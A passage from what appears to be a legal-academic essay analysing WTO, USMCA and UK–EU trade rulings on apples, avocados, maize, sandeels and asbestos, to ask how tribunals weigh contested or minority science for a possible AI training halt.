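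Schropp agrees with most of the results in the apples case but thinks the Appellate Body gave panels too little guidance on what they must leave alone. He asks how letting a panel examine every assumption, range and omission differs from letting it decide that the whole assessment is incorrect. Some choices, such as which kinds of harm to include and how to weigh them, involve values, and he would put these beyond review. He would also have panels distinguish real gaps in the science from fake ones. A gap is fake if the government ignores existing evidence. Probably no literature existed on how close Australian fruit handlers are to vulnerable plants, so experts had to fill that gap. When a gap is real, he thinks a panel should ask only whether the experts worked in a systematic, transparent and well-documented way.

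The Appellate Body's approach can accommodate much of this, since the Appellate Body accepted expert judgement under uncertainty and objected mainly to how Australia had used and explained that judgement. Schropp's distinction would still be useful where one part of an assessment has no direct evidence but the evidence as a whole is sufficient, because Article 5.7 does not help in that situation. His account of the hormones case is less convincing. He says the 2008 test suited that dispute because the European studies had effectively established the link to harm, but even the expert most favourable to Europe called the evidence of actual harm weak.

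He also noticed that the Appellate Body, after repeating a dozen times that conclusions need support in the evidence the government "relied upon", began to refer to the "available" evidence. A government could perhaps have met the first standard by citing only dissenting scientists, but the second lets a Panel ask how it treated everyone else's studies. Still, the treaty requires governments only to take the available evidence into account, so a government that discusses the majority's studies and explains why it prefers the minority's should still be able to comply.

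Peel (2012), in *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)*, makes the more basic criticism that the case law offers no strong rationale for the standard of review. She argues that the standard should vary with the kind of risk. Fire blight, which scientists have studied for two centuries, might then get stricter review than a substance whose effects they barely understand. The Appellate Body did offer some rationale, arguing that trade specialists can follow an argument even if they cannot do the research. That is a sensible division of labour, but it does not explain why they should examine an assessment of a poorly understood danger as strictly as any other. Peel's proposal is difficult to apply because the Panel would first have to decide which kind of risk a case involves. The two governments would disagree about that as well, so the Panel would have to settle a scientific question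 before it knew how much to defer.

### The end of the ban

WTO members adopted the ruling on 17 December 2010, according to the University of Reading (2010). Australia's first analysis had taken more than six years, but Schropp reports that it completed a new draft within six months of the appeal ruling. In the draft, Australia concluded that New Zealand growers' standard commercial practices already kept the risk from all three pests within its chosen level of protection, so no additional quarantine measures were necessary. Australia lifted the ban in 2011 (Lewis, 2011, *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*). Having just lost the case, Australia had an obvious reason to reach this conclusion, but the speed of the change suggests that the old restrictions had depended heavily on the overestimates.

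## Costa Rica's avocado rules (2022) and Mexico's maize measures (2024): restrictions that failed on the science

In the apples case, nobody asked the Appellate Body to reject the studies that Australia cited. But in a dispute between Mexico and Costa Rica over avocados, part of Costa Rica's scientific basis was its own finding that a certain plant disease did not occur in the country. In April 2022, a WTO Panel found that this did not count as legitimate science.

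### The viroid and the certificate

The disease comes from the avocado sunblotch viroid, a ring of RNA 247 units long. It infects every variety of avocado and nothing else. Some infected trees have streaked branches, cracked bark and discoloured fruit, but others look healthy, so inspectors need laboratory tests to find it reliably. It spreads through grafting, seeds, pollen, joined roots and contaminated tools. Costa Rica's assessors reported that infected trees of the common Hass variety lose 15 to 30% of their yield even without symptoms.

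In the spring of 2015 Costa Rica stopped importing avocados from Mexico and eight other countries, as reported in The Tico Times' *Costa Rica ban on Mexican avocados goes to World Trade Organization* (2015). Mondaq describes the halt as temporary, pending a pest risk analysis. Mexico requested consultations at the WTO in March 2017. Costa Rica's plant health service issued its risk assessment as two reports in July and set the import conditions in January 2018.

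Mexico could meet these conditions by certifying that the avocados were free of the viroid, by certifying that they came from a production site Costa Rica had recognised as free of it, or by agreeing with Costa Rica on a joint programme of safeguards. Costa Rica would also test every shipment on arrival. Mexico refused to issue the certificates.

Costa Rica worried that infected avocados imported for eating could harm its trees if their seeds grew. Most of its growers raised their own seedlings or grafting material instead of buying from regulated nurseries, and they might plant seeds from the imported fruit. The assessors called this "diversion from intended use". A discarded seed might also germinate on its own.

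### Did Costa Rica have the viroid already?

Costa Rica based its whole case on the assumption that the viroid was not already in the country. Mexico said it was, and submitted a memorandum from a research centre at the University of Costa Rica, statements from nursery workers and traders, and laboratory results from trees sampled between 2014 and 2016. Mexico also pointed out that it had sold avocados to Costa Rica for more than 20 years without Costa Rica complaining about a shipment. The Panel understood Mexico's suspicion but held that Mexico had not proved the viroid was present.

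The Panel then considered separately whether Costa Rica's own finding of absence was sound enough to support a risk assessment. It repeated the 2008 test, including the rule on minority views. It said it would decide only whether the finding was legitimate by the standards of the scientific community, not whether it was correct. *コスタリカ―生鮮アボカドの輸入に関する措置（DS524）*, a Japanese study of the case by the legal scholar So (2022), follows this part of the Panel's report closely.

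Costa Rica had based the finding on a few publications and on its own sampling surveys. The Panel found that the publications were not enough to establish absence, and it found a long list of faults in the surveys:

- The two surveys made before the risk assessment lacked specific information about their design.
- The inspectors had concentrated on the main growing areas, and so had not assessed other places where they might have found the disease.
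- Costa Rica said it had sampled wild and backyard trees but could not show this, and it had no method for sampling them.
- It also said that it regularly checked nurseries and waste sites, but the Panel could not confirm this from the record.
- The statistical formula was valid, but Costa Rica had used figures for the planted area that differed from the officially reported ones.
- Nobody could show that a protocol with a complete sampling method had existed for any of the surveys.
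- Some trees had given false positive or doubtful results in 2014 and unusual ones in 2015. The Panel could not tell whether anyone had tested those trees again.

The Panel concluded that the finding was not reliable enough to count as legitimate science. It reached the same conclusion about surveys from 2017 to 2019, which Costa Rica had offered as confirmation.

The four-step test checks more than a scientist's credentials. Costa Rica relied on its national plant health service, which is presumably as qualified as anyone to say which diseases the country has. The service's finding failed because the service could not show how it had reached that conclusion.

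The Panel arguably examined the evidence too closely for a step that is supposed to be lenient. But it did not ask Costa Rica to prove that no tree was infected, which would be difficult because a survey can always miss one. Most of the faults it found were gaps in the records, and other scientists cannot judge a survey's rigour without knowing where the samples came from and how the inspectors chose them. Requiring this information does favour countries with well-funded agencies that keep good records.

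It is also debatable whether the finding belonged under this step. Costa Rica's samples were evidence, from which it inferred that the whole country was free of the viroid. The apples case distinguished science from reasoning, so the Panel could have treated that inference as reasoning and asked whether the samples sufficiently supported it. Costa Rica would almost certainly have lost under that approach too.

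### The journal articles passed

The Panel accepted that most of the evidence Costa Rica cited came from respected sources, such as articles in scientific journals, and was legitimate in itself. In his introduction, So mentions several scientific grounds that failed as legitimate science, but in his detailed account the Panel said this only of the finding of absence and its later confirmation.

The assessors gave no evidence for some of their claims, and for others they cited a source that supported the claim only partly or not at all. They also ignored relevant information in studies they had cited, and did not discuss how good any of the studies were. The Panel therefore could not tell how much weight the assessors had given each study.

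The evidence was thinnest on the two ways an imported seed could become a tree. After a four-day online meeting with the governments and its experts in December 2020, the Panel found that the assessment contained too little scientific evidence that Costa Ricans planted seeds from imported avocados or that discarded seeds sprouted by themselves. The assessors had not estimated how often either happened, in numbers or in words. They had also overestimated spontaneous germination by ignoring differences in soil and climate between regions.

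This was a serious gap, because an infected supermarket avocado can hardly start an outbreak unless its seed grows into a tree. The assessors acknowledged uncertainty about planting but did not say how much, and they did not mention any uncertainty about germination.

### Scores without reasons

Costa Rica's assessors followed a manual that required them to score each risk factor from zero to three and add up the scores. They gave the viroid 14.63 of 15 points for entry, 7 of 12 for establishment, 14 of 18 for spread and 4 of 6 for the consequences. The total of 39.63 out of 51 counted as a high risk.

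The Panel found that this method overlooked that several things must all happen for the viroid to enter: the fruit must be infected, inspectors must miss it, and the viroid must reach a tree. The probabilities of these steps multiply. If each of four steps has a one in ten chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four happening is one in 10,000.

Adding the points together hides this. The assessors gave about 2.6 points to the viroid's chance of reaching a suitable tree. If they had given it zero, the entry score would still have been about 12 out of 15 and the total would have fallen only to about 37 out of 51, even though the number of infected avocados arriving does not matter if the viroid cannot reach a tree.

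The manual caused other problems too. It was written for pests in general, and the assessors often copied its standard descriptions without adapting them to the viroid. They gave almost no attention to how fast the viroid multiplies and spreads, although the Panel considered this central to whether it could establish itself. They also scored factors that had nothing to do with the viroid. For example, the section on spread has an entry for natural enemies, which seems more relevant to an insect than to a viroid, which is a ring of RNA.

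To assess the consequences, the reports listed possible effects, such as lower yields and lost export markets, and cited an estimate by Vallejo Pérez and colleagues of US$6,650 in annual losses per hectare. The Panel held that mentioning economic effects without a specific explanation did not amount to evaluating them.

Costa Rica's risk assessment was vaguer than Australia's and also failed. It used words and simple scores, which the treaty allows. But the assessors did not give their reasoning, and the Panel counted this against Costa Rica because nobody could then determine whether the reasoning was objective and coherent.

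According to So, the case confirms a duty to explain. Some scholars had argued that governments have wide freedom to choose the science they rely on, because it need not reflect the majority view. In reply, So argues that this freedom has limits, since a panel can review the legitimacy of the chosen science.

### Where the finding of absence mattered most

The reasoning was so flawed that Costa Rica would probably have lost under Article 5.1 even with a perfect survey. The finding of absence mattered more to the discrimination claim.

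Costa Rica imposed strict conditions on avocados from countries with the viroid but had no comparable rule for its own avocados. It justified this by claiming that its own were free of the disease. Once the Panel had rejected the science behind that claim, the difference in treatment had no scientific basis. According to the WTO report, the rules discriminated arbitrarily or unjustifiably between Costa Rica and Mexico and were a disguised restriction on trade. A failure at the respected-source step can therefore invalidate a risk assessment and also remove a government's answer to the charge of protectionism.

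Mexico also complained that Costa Rica accepted avocados from other countries where the viroid was present. It lost on this point because those countries had issued the certificates and Mexico had chosen not to. In a second Japanese commentary, *コスタリカ－メキシコ産生アボカドに対する輸入制限措置*, 小林 (Kobayashi) thinks this answer is open to debate.

The Panel accepted Costa Rica's chosen level of protection, the "maximum level of phytosanitary protection", because Costa Rica had stated it before adopting the measures and had used it consistently. Mexico had argued that it was too imprecise.

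Mexico failed to show that a milder measure would have achieved this level of protection. It proposed certificates that the fruit showed no symptoms, but these would have missed infected fruit that looked healthy. Its better proposal was for Costa Rica to stop people from planting the seeds of avocados sold for eating, as Chile does. The Panel thought this might have worked, depending on whether the viroid was already in the country, how likely it was to enter, and how often people planted seeds. Costa Rica's poor assessment had left all of these uncertain, so the Panel could not compare the protection this proposal would give with the level Costa Rica wanted. Mexico had to prove its alternative was good enough, so it lost the claim. Costa Rica's poor assessment therefore helped it on this claim, but its rules still failed.

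The two governments had agreed to send any appeal to arbitration, but neither appealed. WTO members adopted the report on 31 May 2022. Costa Rica's president, Rodrigo Chaves, later announced the end of the restriction, according to FreshPlaza's *Mexican avocados Costa Rica lifts restrictions on the fruit after seven years*.

### Mexico's maize measures

Mexico was soon defending a restriction of its own, under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), a regional trade treaty with its own dispute panels. In February 2023 its president issued a decree against genetically engineered maize, which tolerates weedkillers such as glyphosate or resists pests. USTR's *United States Prevails USMCA Dispute Biotech Corn* describes the two measures the United States challenged. One immediately banned this maize in dough and tortillas. The other instructed government agencies to replace it gradually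 in other food and in animal feed. Mexico is the largest export market for American maize and bought $5.6 billion worth in 2024.

The case was also about biodiversity, the rights of Indigenous peoples, and Mexico's freedom to decide what its people eat. But the panel classified both measures as sanitary and phytosanitary, so Mexico needed a scientific basis for them.

The USMCA panel issued its final report on 20 December 2024, and CBAN's *Excerpt from the Final Report* (2024) reproduces the conclusions. The first violation the panel found was that Mexico had based its measures neither on relevant international standards nor on an assessment of the risk "as appropriate to the circumstances". Article 5.1 of the WTO's SPS Agreement contains the same phrase. WTO rulings do not bind a USMCA panel, but they are the obvious guide to wording that the two treaties share.

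Mexico therefore failed at an earlier stage of the analysis than Costa Rica. The four steps are for reviewing a risk assessment, and the panel found that Mexico had not based its measures on one that met the treaty's requirements. The measures would have failed even if Mexico's scientists were qualified and respected.

Mexico could cite a dossier of studies, compiled by its national science council in 2020, on possible harm from engineered maize and glyphosate. But such a dossier shows at most that harm is possible. A risk assessment would also have to evaluate the potential harm from the maize Mexicans actually eat, taking into account the varieties, amounts and residues they consume. Europe had failed on the same point in the first hormones case.

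Mexico had a good reason to do its own risk assessment. Mexicans eat far more maize than Americans do, much of it as tortillas, so a foreign assessment that assumes a typical American diet may underestimate their exposure. A respected scientist could challenge the official assessments on this ground without proving that engineered maize is harmful. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine and suggested that it pursue them through a proper risk assessment, which the concerns alone could not replace. The USMCA allows provisional measures, but a government that adopts one still has to complete a risk assessment.

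The United States won all seven of its claims, as USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute* records. In February 2025 Mexico declared the two measures without effect. The following month it amended its constitution to ban planting genetically engineered maize, but the ban did not stop imports of the grain.

### Panama's restrictions on Costa Rican food

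Costa Rica won a dispute against Panama in December 2024, the same month as the maize ruling. A WTO Panel found against Panama's restrictions on imports of Costa Rican strawberries, pineapples, bananas, plantains, dairy products and meat.

Panama defended its fruit restrictions mainly as provisional measures, arguing that Costa Rica had provided too little scientific evidence. The Panel rejected this defence, according to The Tico Times' *WTO Rules in Favor of Costa Rica in Trade Dispute Against Panama* (2024). An importer may still be able to carry out an adequate risk assessment when an exporter is slow to answer questions.

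Export Compliance Daily's *Panama Restrictions on Costa Rican Ag Violates WTO Rules Dispute Panel Says* (2024) reports that the Panel found the assessment behind Panama's pineapple restriction unscientific. Panama had also restricted Costa Rican pineapples but not Colombian avocados, although conditions for the pest, the pink hibiscus mealybug, were similar in the two countries. The avocado case had also involved both weak science and unequal treatment. Panama does not seem to have relied on a minority view, so the ruling adds little to the law on dissenting scientists. The avocado Panel's ruling is still the clearest recent restatement of that law.

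### Gathering the science after the decision

Costa Rica stopped avocado imports from Mexico in 2015 and finished its risk assessment in 2017, four months after Mexico had gone to the WTO. Finishing the assessment after stopping the imports did not in itself break WTO rules, and the same was true of the timing of Europe's hormone studies.

But the avocado Panel repeated a warning from the Japanese apples case that preconceived views about a measure should not distort the risk assessment, and that a government should not use the assessment to justify a decision it has already made. Costa Rica's assessors recommended three kinds of safeguard without making the comparison with other possible measures that the treaty requires, or explaining why they preferred these. When imports have already stopped, assessors have little reason to look for a milder measure.

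A government that gathers its science late will also tend to collect the papers that support what it has done. Each paper may be respectable, as most of Costa Rica's were, but the government will have difficulty showing how its assessors weighed those papers against the rest of the evidence. Article 5.2 requires governments to take the available evidence into account, and Costa Rica lost under it partly because its assessors had not explained this weighing. A government that relies on dissenting scientists would need to explain it even more carefully, because the complainant will present the majority's studies.

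Some evidence is also hard to produce later. Europe could commission new residue studies because scientists can measure hormones in beef at any time. But Costa Rica needed to show how its inspectors had chosen trees in 2014 and 2015, and new surveys could not supply the missing records. New surveys could have provided evidence that the viroid was absent, but only if inspectors documented their method better.

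A government can still restrict first and assess later under Article 5.7 if a danger is urgent and the evidence is insufficient. It then has to let its assessors reach a conclusion that would end the restriction, as Australia's did after the apples ruling. It also helps if the assessors write down their methods, their reasons for trusting the dissenters and their rejected alternatives as they work, before another government files a complaint.

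## The British sandeel fishing ban (2025): a tribunal outside the WTO reviews contested science

The British and Scottish governments received scientific advice before they closed the UK's part of the North Sea to sandeel fishing in March 2024. The EU challenged the closures, and in April 2025 a tribunal accepted the science behind both. It still ruled against the closure of English waters, because the ministers responsible had not weighed the EU's treaty rights.

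Sandeels are small fish that many larger animals eat. Kittiwakes, puffins and other seabirds depend on them, especially when feeding chicks. Both governments hoped that more sandeels would help the birds recover. Factories, many of them in Denmark, turn the fish into fishmeal and oil. The closures applied to boats of every nationality, but the EU held about 97% of the 2024 North Sea sandeel quota and the UK 3%.

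The EU brought this dispute under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which has governed relations between the UK and the EU since Brexit, rather than at the WTO. It was the first case under the treaty's dispute rules (Procter, 2025, *Sandeels and Sovereignty*). Those rules provide for a tribunal of three arbitrators appointed for a single dispute, and a treaty on AI would probably do the same. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Ruling in Arbitration Concerning UK-Sandeel* (2025), the EU requested the tribunal on 25 October 2024 and the arbitrators ruled unanimously on 28 April 2025. Both sides could comment on a draft of the ruling, but neither could appeal.

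### What counts as the "best available scientific advice"

Under the treaty, a government must base its fishing rules on the "best available scientific advice". That advice should come mainly from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body that advises on fish stocks. Both sides agreed that a government could also rely on its own scientific agencies.

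The UK wanted the tribunal to leave "scientific" undefined, as the International Court of Justice had done in a case about whaling. The tribunal thought the term needed more precision. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), it held that scientific advice should be objective, transparent and based on evidence, and should be methodologically rigorous within a scientific discipline. Transparent advice is open to scrutiny and corroboration by others. Costa Rica would have had trouble meeting that requirement with its avocado surveys, because sampling records were missing.

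The tribunal read "best" as a comparison with the other advice available, so a government does not need the best advice imaginable. "Available" also includes advice that the government did not have but could reasonably have obtained at the time, if it would have improved the decision.

A complainant can challenge the advice in two ways. It can point to better advice, or to stronger evidence that would have led to better advice. It can also show that the advice is so deeply flawed in itself that it could not be the best available. The UK argued that the EU could not succeed without competing scientific evidence. The tribunal disagreed, finding that the EU did not have to build a rival model but that the faults it alleged had to be very clear.

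The measure must also have a "rational or objective relationship" to the advice, but it does not have to conform to that advice, and ministers may weigh other relevant factors.

### A flawed model that was good enough

The EU mainly attacked a computer model of the North Sea food web. Two scientists, Mackinson and Daskalov, had spent six years developing the original, and an ICES working group approved a later version in 2015. Three British agencies (Natural England, Cefas and the JNCC) updated its data to 2020 and used it to predict that closing all UK waters to sandeel fishing would increase the total weight of North Sea seabirds by 7% in around ten years. The tribunal accepted that the updated model was no longer the one ICES had approved.

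To estimate how much fishing would stop, the agencies calculated that 58% of the catch came from UK waters. They counted only British and EU boats, because no public data showed where Norwegian boats had caught their fish. If the Norwegians fished mostly outside UK waters, the true share was lower and the closure would help seabirds less. The EU put the share at 39%.

The tribunal could not work out how the EU had reached that figure, or why the agencies had not used other data that included Norway. It thought the omission raised questions about the agencies' rigour and had probably led them to overestimate the benefits. But the agencies had also tested a share of 38%, and in that case seabirds still increased by 4%. The tribunal found that the flaw alone was not serious enough to disqualify the advice.

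The EU's other criticisms fared no better:

- **Age of the fish.** The model treated all sandeels as one group, although kittiwakes with chicks eat young sandeels and the boats catch older ones. The tribunal was not convinced that the agencies could reasonably have obtained the data to separate them.
- **Location of the birds.** The model spread predators evenly across the North Sea. The EU considered this probably the most important flaw and pointed to an add-on that maps where species live. It did not show that the necessary data existed for the North Sea.
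- **Types of bird.** The agencies combined diving and surface-feeding birds in their results, although the model separated them. The tribunal found this hard to understand, but it did not affect the predicted total.
- **Future fishing.** The model assumed constant fishing pressure until 2100. The UK called this a standard convention for comparing scenarios, and the EU did not prove that it was unjustified.

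The tribunal observed that "it is always possible to highlight flaws in ecosystem models," and it did not want to discourage governments from using them alongside other evidence. The agencies had also reviewed the scientific literature, and the EU did not dispute the quality of that review. Scotland had used no model of its own, only a literature review that the EU accepted as the best available advice.

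The tribunal treated the overestimate more leniently than WTO adjudicators treated those in Australia's apple analysis, which contributed to the ruling against the restrictions. One reason is that both sides in the sandeel case agreed that a flaw counted only if it materially changed the results. The overestimate also mattered less, because seabirds would have benefited somewhat even on the EU's figure, whereas Australia dropped its extra requirements after redoing its analysis.

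The burden of proof also helped the UK. The arbitrators said several times that they could not assess a technical point, and this counted against the EU because, as the complainant, it had to prove its case. It had offered neither a competing body of evidence nor an expert witness. A tribunal that hesitates to judge a model will tend not to overturn the government's science, which helps careless governments as well as cautious ones.

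### Did the science support closing everything?

The EU's second argument, which did not depend on the model, was that the studies supported a closure only where kittiwakes feed while raising chicks, because other predators could find food elsewhere.

The tribunal thought this reading of the advice was too narrow. The Scottish review had found that a sandbank may take several years to recover after heavy fishing, and that more sandeels might also benefit seals and porpoises. ICES had said that its catch advice could not account for the food that nesting seabirds need locally, and that national rules would have to do so. But ICES had also said it made sense to examine how closures could be targeted to bring the most benefit at the least cost. The tribunal found the English closure a reasonable conclusion from this advice, without deciding that it was the only or best one.

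Scottish officials had acknowledged that their predictions were highly uncertain, and they relied partly on precaution. Under the treaty's precautionary approach to fisheries, a lack of adequate scientific information does not justify postponing conservation measures. The tribunal agreed that governments may use this approach where the science is uncertain. It did not decide whether precaution could justify a measure based on deficient advice, since it had found the advice good enough. The UK conceded that a government could not in good faith invoke precaution after choosing not to seek readily available information.

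### How the tribunal used WTO rulings

The EU had filed the 2008 hormones ruling as a legal authority, and it argued in language similar to the ruling's that the British model was not "reputable science". The tribunal accepted that it could take the WTO agreements into account when interpreting the treaty, but it made little use of WTO case law. It saw no need to adopt the WTO's approach to the burden of proof or to discuss particular WTO decisions on discrimination. It did not find WTO case law particularly helpful on proportionality, and it did not cite the 2008 ruling in its analysis of the scientific advice.

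The tribunal's method was nevertheless similar. The treaty required an "objective assessment of the matter", the same phrase that applies to WTO panels. The arbitrators said they could not offer scientific advice, and they agreed with both sides that they did not need to resolve scientific controversies. They checked for rigour and for an objective link between the advice and the measure. The 2008 test may therefore influence tribunals outside the WTO, but a government cannot assume that one will apply it.

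The tribunal did not mention minority views in its analysis of the science either. The UK did not need a rule allowing governments to rely on minority opinion, because its own agencies had written the English advice and ICES supported national action.

### Does "best available" leave less room for a minority?

The sandeel standard is probably harder than the 2008 test for a government that relies on minority science. The 2008 test lets a government choose a respected minority view without showing that it is better than the majority's, whereas under the sandeel standard the other side can win by producing better advice. The government would therefore have to defend the dissenters' work as the best available. That would be harder still under a treaty that names an official body as the principal adviser, since such a body will usually represent the mainstream.

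However, "best" refers to the quality of the advice, not the number of scientists who agree with it, so a careful study by a few researchers could be better than a careless consensus. It also makes sense to compare pieces of advice only when they answer the same question. ICES advised on how many sandeels boats could catch but did not fully account for what predators needed, so the British agencies did not have to show that ICES was wrong. A minority that studied a danger the official body had not assessed would be in a similar position.

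It is unclear how a tribunal would compare two rival sets of scientific advice. The EU attacked the flaws in the British advice instead of presenting a better alternative, so the arbitrators never had to choose. Choosing might have required them to settle the kind of controversy they wanted to avoid. A tribunal of lawyers in that position would be tempted to follow the official scientific body, which is bad for a minority even if its work is good.

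### Why the English closure failed

The treaty requires more than sound science. A government making fishing rules must also "have regard" to a list of principles. One of them is applying proportionate and non-discriminatory measures while preserving each side's freedom to regulate.

The UK argued that this duty only required ministers to consider proportionality in good faith, after which they could adopt a disproportionate measure. The EU argued that the measure itself had to reflect the principle. The tribunal took a position in between. Ministers must identify the relevant considerations, engage with them and reach a reasoned decision, but the measure does not have to pass a strict proportionality test. Its benefits need not exceed its costs, partly because seabirds and fishing revenue cannot be measured in a common unit. However, the measure becomes more doubtful the more its harm exceeds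 its benefit.

The English decision rested mainly on advice to ministers dated 14 September 2023. Officials had considered the expected benefits to wildlife and the costs to the EU's fishing industry. An earlier government assessment had valued the sandeels that EU boats landed from English waters at £41.2 million a year. Officials thought the boats could catch other fish or move to EU waters. The tribunal suspected that this understated the costs, but it could not find a serious error.

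The English decision-makers had failed to weigh the EU's right of access. When the UK left the EU's common fisheries system, the two sides agreed on an adjustment period from 1 January 2021 to 30 June 2026, during which each promised the other's boats full access to its waters for the listed fish, including sandeels. The UK could still restrict fishing for conservation. But the tribunal held that losing a treaty right is different from losing income, because the right also gives both sides stability and predictability.

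None of the English decision documents cited to the tribunal mentioned the adjustment period. The September advice merely asserted that the closure did not contravene any access obligations. Officials had not analysed why the closure was too urgent to wait until the adjustment period ended, or considered the trade-offs of delaying it. The tribunal concluded that this omission compromised the whole weighing exercise.

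The UK objected to the draft ruling, saying that the minister self-evidently knew about the adjustment period and that it had been denied the chance to submit more evidence, possibly including legally privileged documents. The tribunal replied that knowing about a right is not the same as weighing it. The UK had argued throughout that the adjustment period was legally irrelevant to the decision, and it could have offered evidence in case that argument failed.

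### Why the Scottish closure survived

Scotland also closed all its North Sea waters to sandeel fishing, but its officials had recorded the considerations missing from England's decision. They told ministers about the adjustment period and the duty to give full access. They also explained that the closure was urgent because bird flu had killed large numbers of some seabird species in 2022. They had compared a full closure with partial, seasonal and voluntary ones, and estimated the cost to EU boats at £3.1 million to £4.0 million a year. This was much lower than the cost of England's closure, which may have helped Scotland's case, but the tribunal distinguished the two decisions by what each government had considered.

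England lost because it had not adequately explained why the EU's rights should yield immediately and not two years later. The tribunal mostly judged how well the decision had been made. The EU had argued that nobody who weighed its rights properly could have chosen a total ban, but the tribunal's approval of the Scottish closure is hard to reconcile with that argument.

The EU also proposed a milder measure, closing only the feeding areas of seabirds with chicks. The tribunal found such alternatives useful for examining proportionality but did not treat them as a separate requirement. It could not assess this one because the EU had not defined it precisely enough. The tribunal also rejected the discrimination claim. EU boats bore most of the burden because the treaty gave them most of the quota, and the closures served a genuine conservation purpose.

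### What the United Kingdom had to do next

The tribunal ordered the UK to take the "necessary measures" to comply but did not specify them. The European Commission said the UK had to comply immediately and inform the EU within 30 days (EU Reporter, 2025). The UK could have reopened English waters. Since the fault lay in how ministers had weighed the decision, the UK could presumably also have decided again, giving proper consideration to the EU's access rights and the urgency of acting, and kept the closure if the reasons supported it.

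The UK government promised a good-faith process to bring itself into compliance but did not accept that the ruling obliged it to reverse the closure. Its *Sandeel advice May 2025* (2025) returned to the treaty's principles for a decision on the fishery. The principles it identified as particularly relevant included the environmental, social and economic sustainability of shared stocks, the best available scientific advice, and the need to minimise harm to the marine ecosystem.

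## The French asbestos ban (2001) and the trade rules that would apply to an AI training halt

The sandeel arbitrators made little use of WTO case law, but the Appellate Body had already applied the rule on minority opinion outside the SPS Agreement when it rejected Canada's complaint about a French asbestos ban in March 2001. The ban came under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's basic treaty on goods, which would also govern part of a halt on AI training.

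### The ban and Canada's case for controlled use

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that builders once used widely, mainly in cement. Inhaling the fibres can cause lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer that is nearly always fatal. From 1 January 1997, a French decree banned making, importing or selling asbestos or products containing it. The decree allowed temporary exceptions for products with chrysotile, or white asbestos, where no safer substitute could do the same job. Officials had to review the exceptions every year.

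Canada, which mined chrysotile in Quebec, did not deny that the fibres cause lung cancer. It blamed most of the harm on other types of asbestos and on crumbly materials no longer sold. Modern chrysotile came enclosed in dense cement, and Canada argued that people could handle this safely through "controlled use", which meant special tools, pre-cut parts, breathing protection and decontamination of clothes and equipment. It cited American workplace data, reproduced in the WTO Panel's report, showing that workers handling asbestos-cement sheets under such controls were exposed to an average of about 0.007 fibres per millilitre of air, compared with France's pre-ban limit of 0.1.

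The European Communities, defending France, responded with exposure measurements from people who did not work that way. A roofer repairing asbestos-cement sheeting outdoors with a grinder had a peak exposure of 41 fibres per millilitre, 410 times the French limit. All four scientists the Panel consulted agreed that both chrysotile fibres and chrysotile cement endanger health.

Nobody had specifically studied cancer among building workers, so the experts relied on studies of textile workers in Charleston, in the United States, and on a model in which risk falls with exposure but never reaches zero. Canada preferred studies of Quebec miners and mill workers, which suggested much less harm, but the experts doubted some of the exposure data in them. The Panel accepted the extrapolation from textile workers to builders, whereas Dr Lucier's extrapolation from oestrogen in general to residues in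 beef had failed in the first hormones case. The asbestos experts had a stronger basis, since the textile workers had inhaled the same fibre and developed cancer from it. The GATT also has no equivalent of the SPS Agreement's detailed duty to carry out a risk assessment.

### Paragraph 178

Canada argued on appeal that when scientific evidence conflicts, a panel must decide which side has the greater weight of evidence. The European Communities replied that this rule would stop governments from ever acting on a divergent opinion. It added that the experts and the international health bodies supported its own evidence, so it was not relying on a divergent opinion.

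In paragraph 178 of its report, *European Communities* (2001), the WTO's Appellate Body rejected Canada's argument. It repeated its 1998 sentence about divergent opinions from qualified and respected sources, and said that a government may also rely on such an opinion, in good faith, under Article XX(b) of the GATT. That article permits measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" even if they break other GATT rules. A government setting health policy does not have to follow the majority of scientists automatically, so a Panel does not have to base its decision on the "preponderant" weight of the evidence.

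The case is a weaker precedent for relying on minority science than it looks, because most scientific opinion supported France. The cancer agency IARC had classified chrysotile as a carcinogen since 1977. The Panel had also found that the evidence tended to show a risk "rather than the opposite", which is close to the weighing of evidence that Canada wanted.

France ultimately did not need the exception. The Panel had found that the decree discriminated against Canadian asbestos by treating it worse than "like" products such as cellulose and glass fibres. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because the Panel had refused to consider the health risk when it compared the fibres. Paragraph 178 therefore concerns a defence to a breach that Canada had not proved. A later tribunal would probably still follow it, since the Appellate Body stated the rule in general terms and used it to dismiss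 an argument.

The burden of proof is less favourable to a government here than under the SPS Agreement. Article XX is a defence, so the government that invokes it must show that a risk exists and that its measure is necessary before the complainant has to answer.

### What "necessary" means

A ban is necessary under Article XX(b) if the government has no reasonably available alternative that would achieve the same protection with less conflict with GATT rules. France wanted to halt the spread of asbestos-related risks, and the Panel said it could not question that aim.

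The Appellate Body disagreed with Canada's argument that a government can reject an alternative only if it is impossible to carry out. It said a tribunal should also consider how far the alternative would achieve the goal and how important the goal is. The more vital the interest, the more easily a tribunal can accept a strict measure as necessary, and the Appellate Body called the protection of human life "vital and important in the highest degree".

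Controlled use failed this test. It might work in mines and factories, but France's several hundred thousand building workers moved from site to site and often lacked training, and nobody could supervise people doing repairs at home. One expert thought a significant risk of disease would remain even under good controls. The Appellate Body concluded that France could not reasonably be expected to adopt an alternative that continued "the very risk" it wanted to halt.

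The Panel expected France, as a country with advanced labour laws and specialised agencies, to spend money on enforcement. It said that an alternative does not become unavailable merely because a ban is easier to administer.

Canada also objected that France was replacing a known danger with substitutes whose effects scientists poorly understood. The Panel answered that the evidence showed that the substitutes were less dangerous, and that governments could never legislate on health if they had to wait for certainty about every alternative.

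A necessary measure must still satisfy the opening words of Article XX, known as the chapeau. They forbid a government to apply a measure so that it discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or serves as a disguised restriction on trade. Canada said that France had acted to reassure a panicked population and to help French makers of asbestos substitutes. The Panel found no discrimination in how France applied the decree. It also noted that if public pressure had produced a hasty ban, as Canada claimed, commercial motives were secondary.

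Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because waste tyres catch fire and mosquitoes breed in them. In 2007 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary, but Brazil still lost the case, largely because it had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc for reasons unrelated to health. A government that exempts its allies from an AI measure runs the same risk.

### Science under the GATT and the technical rules

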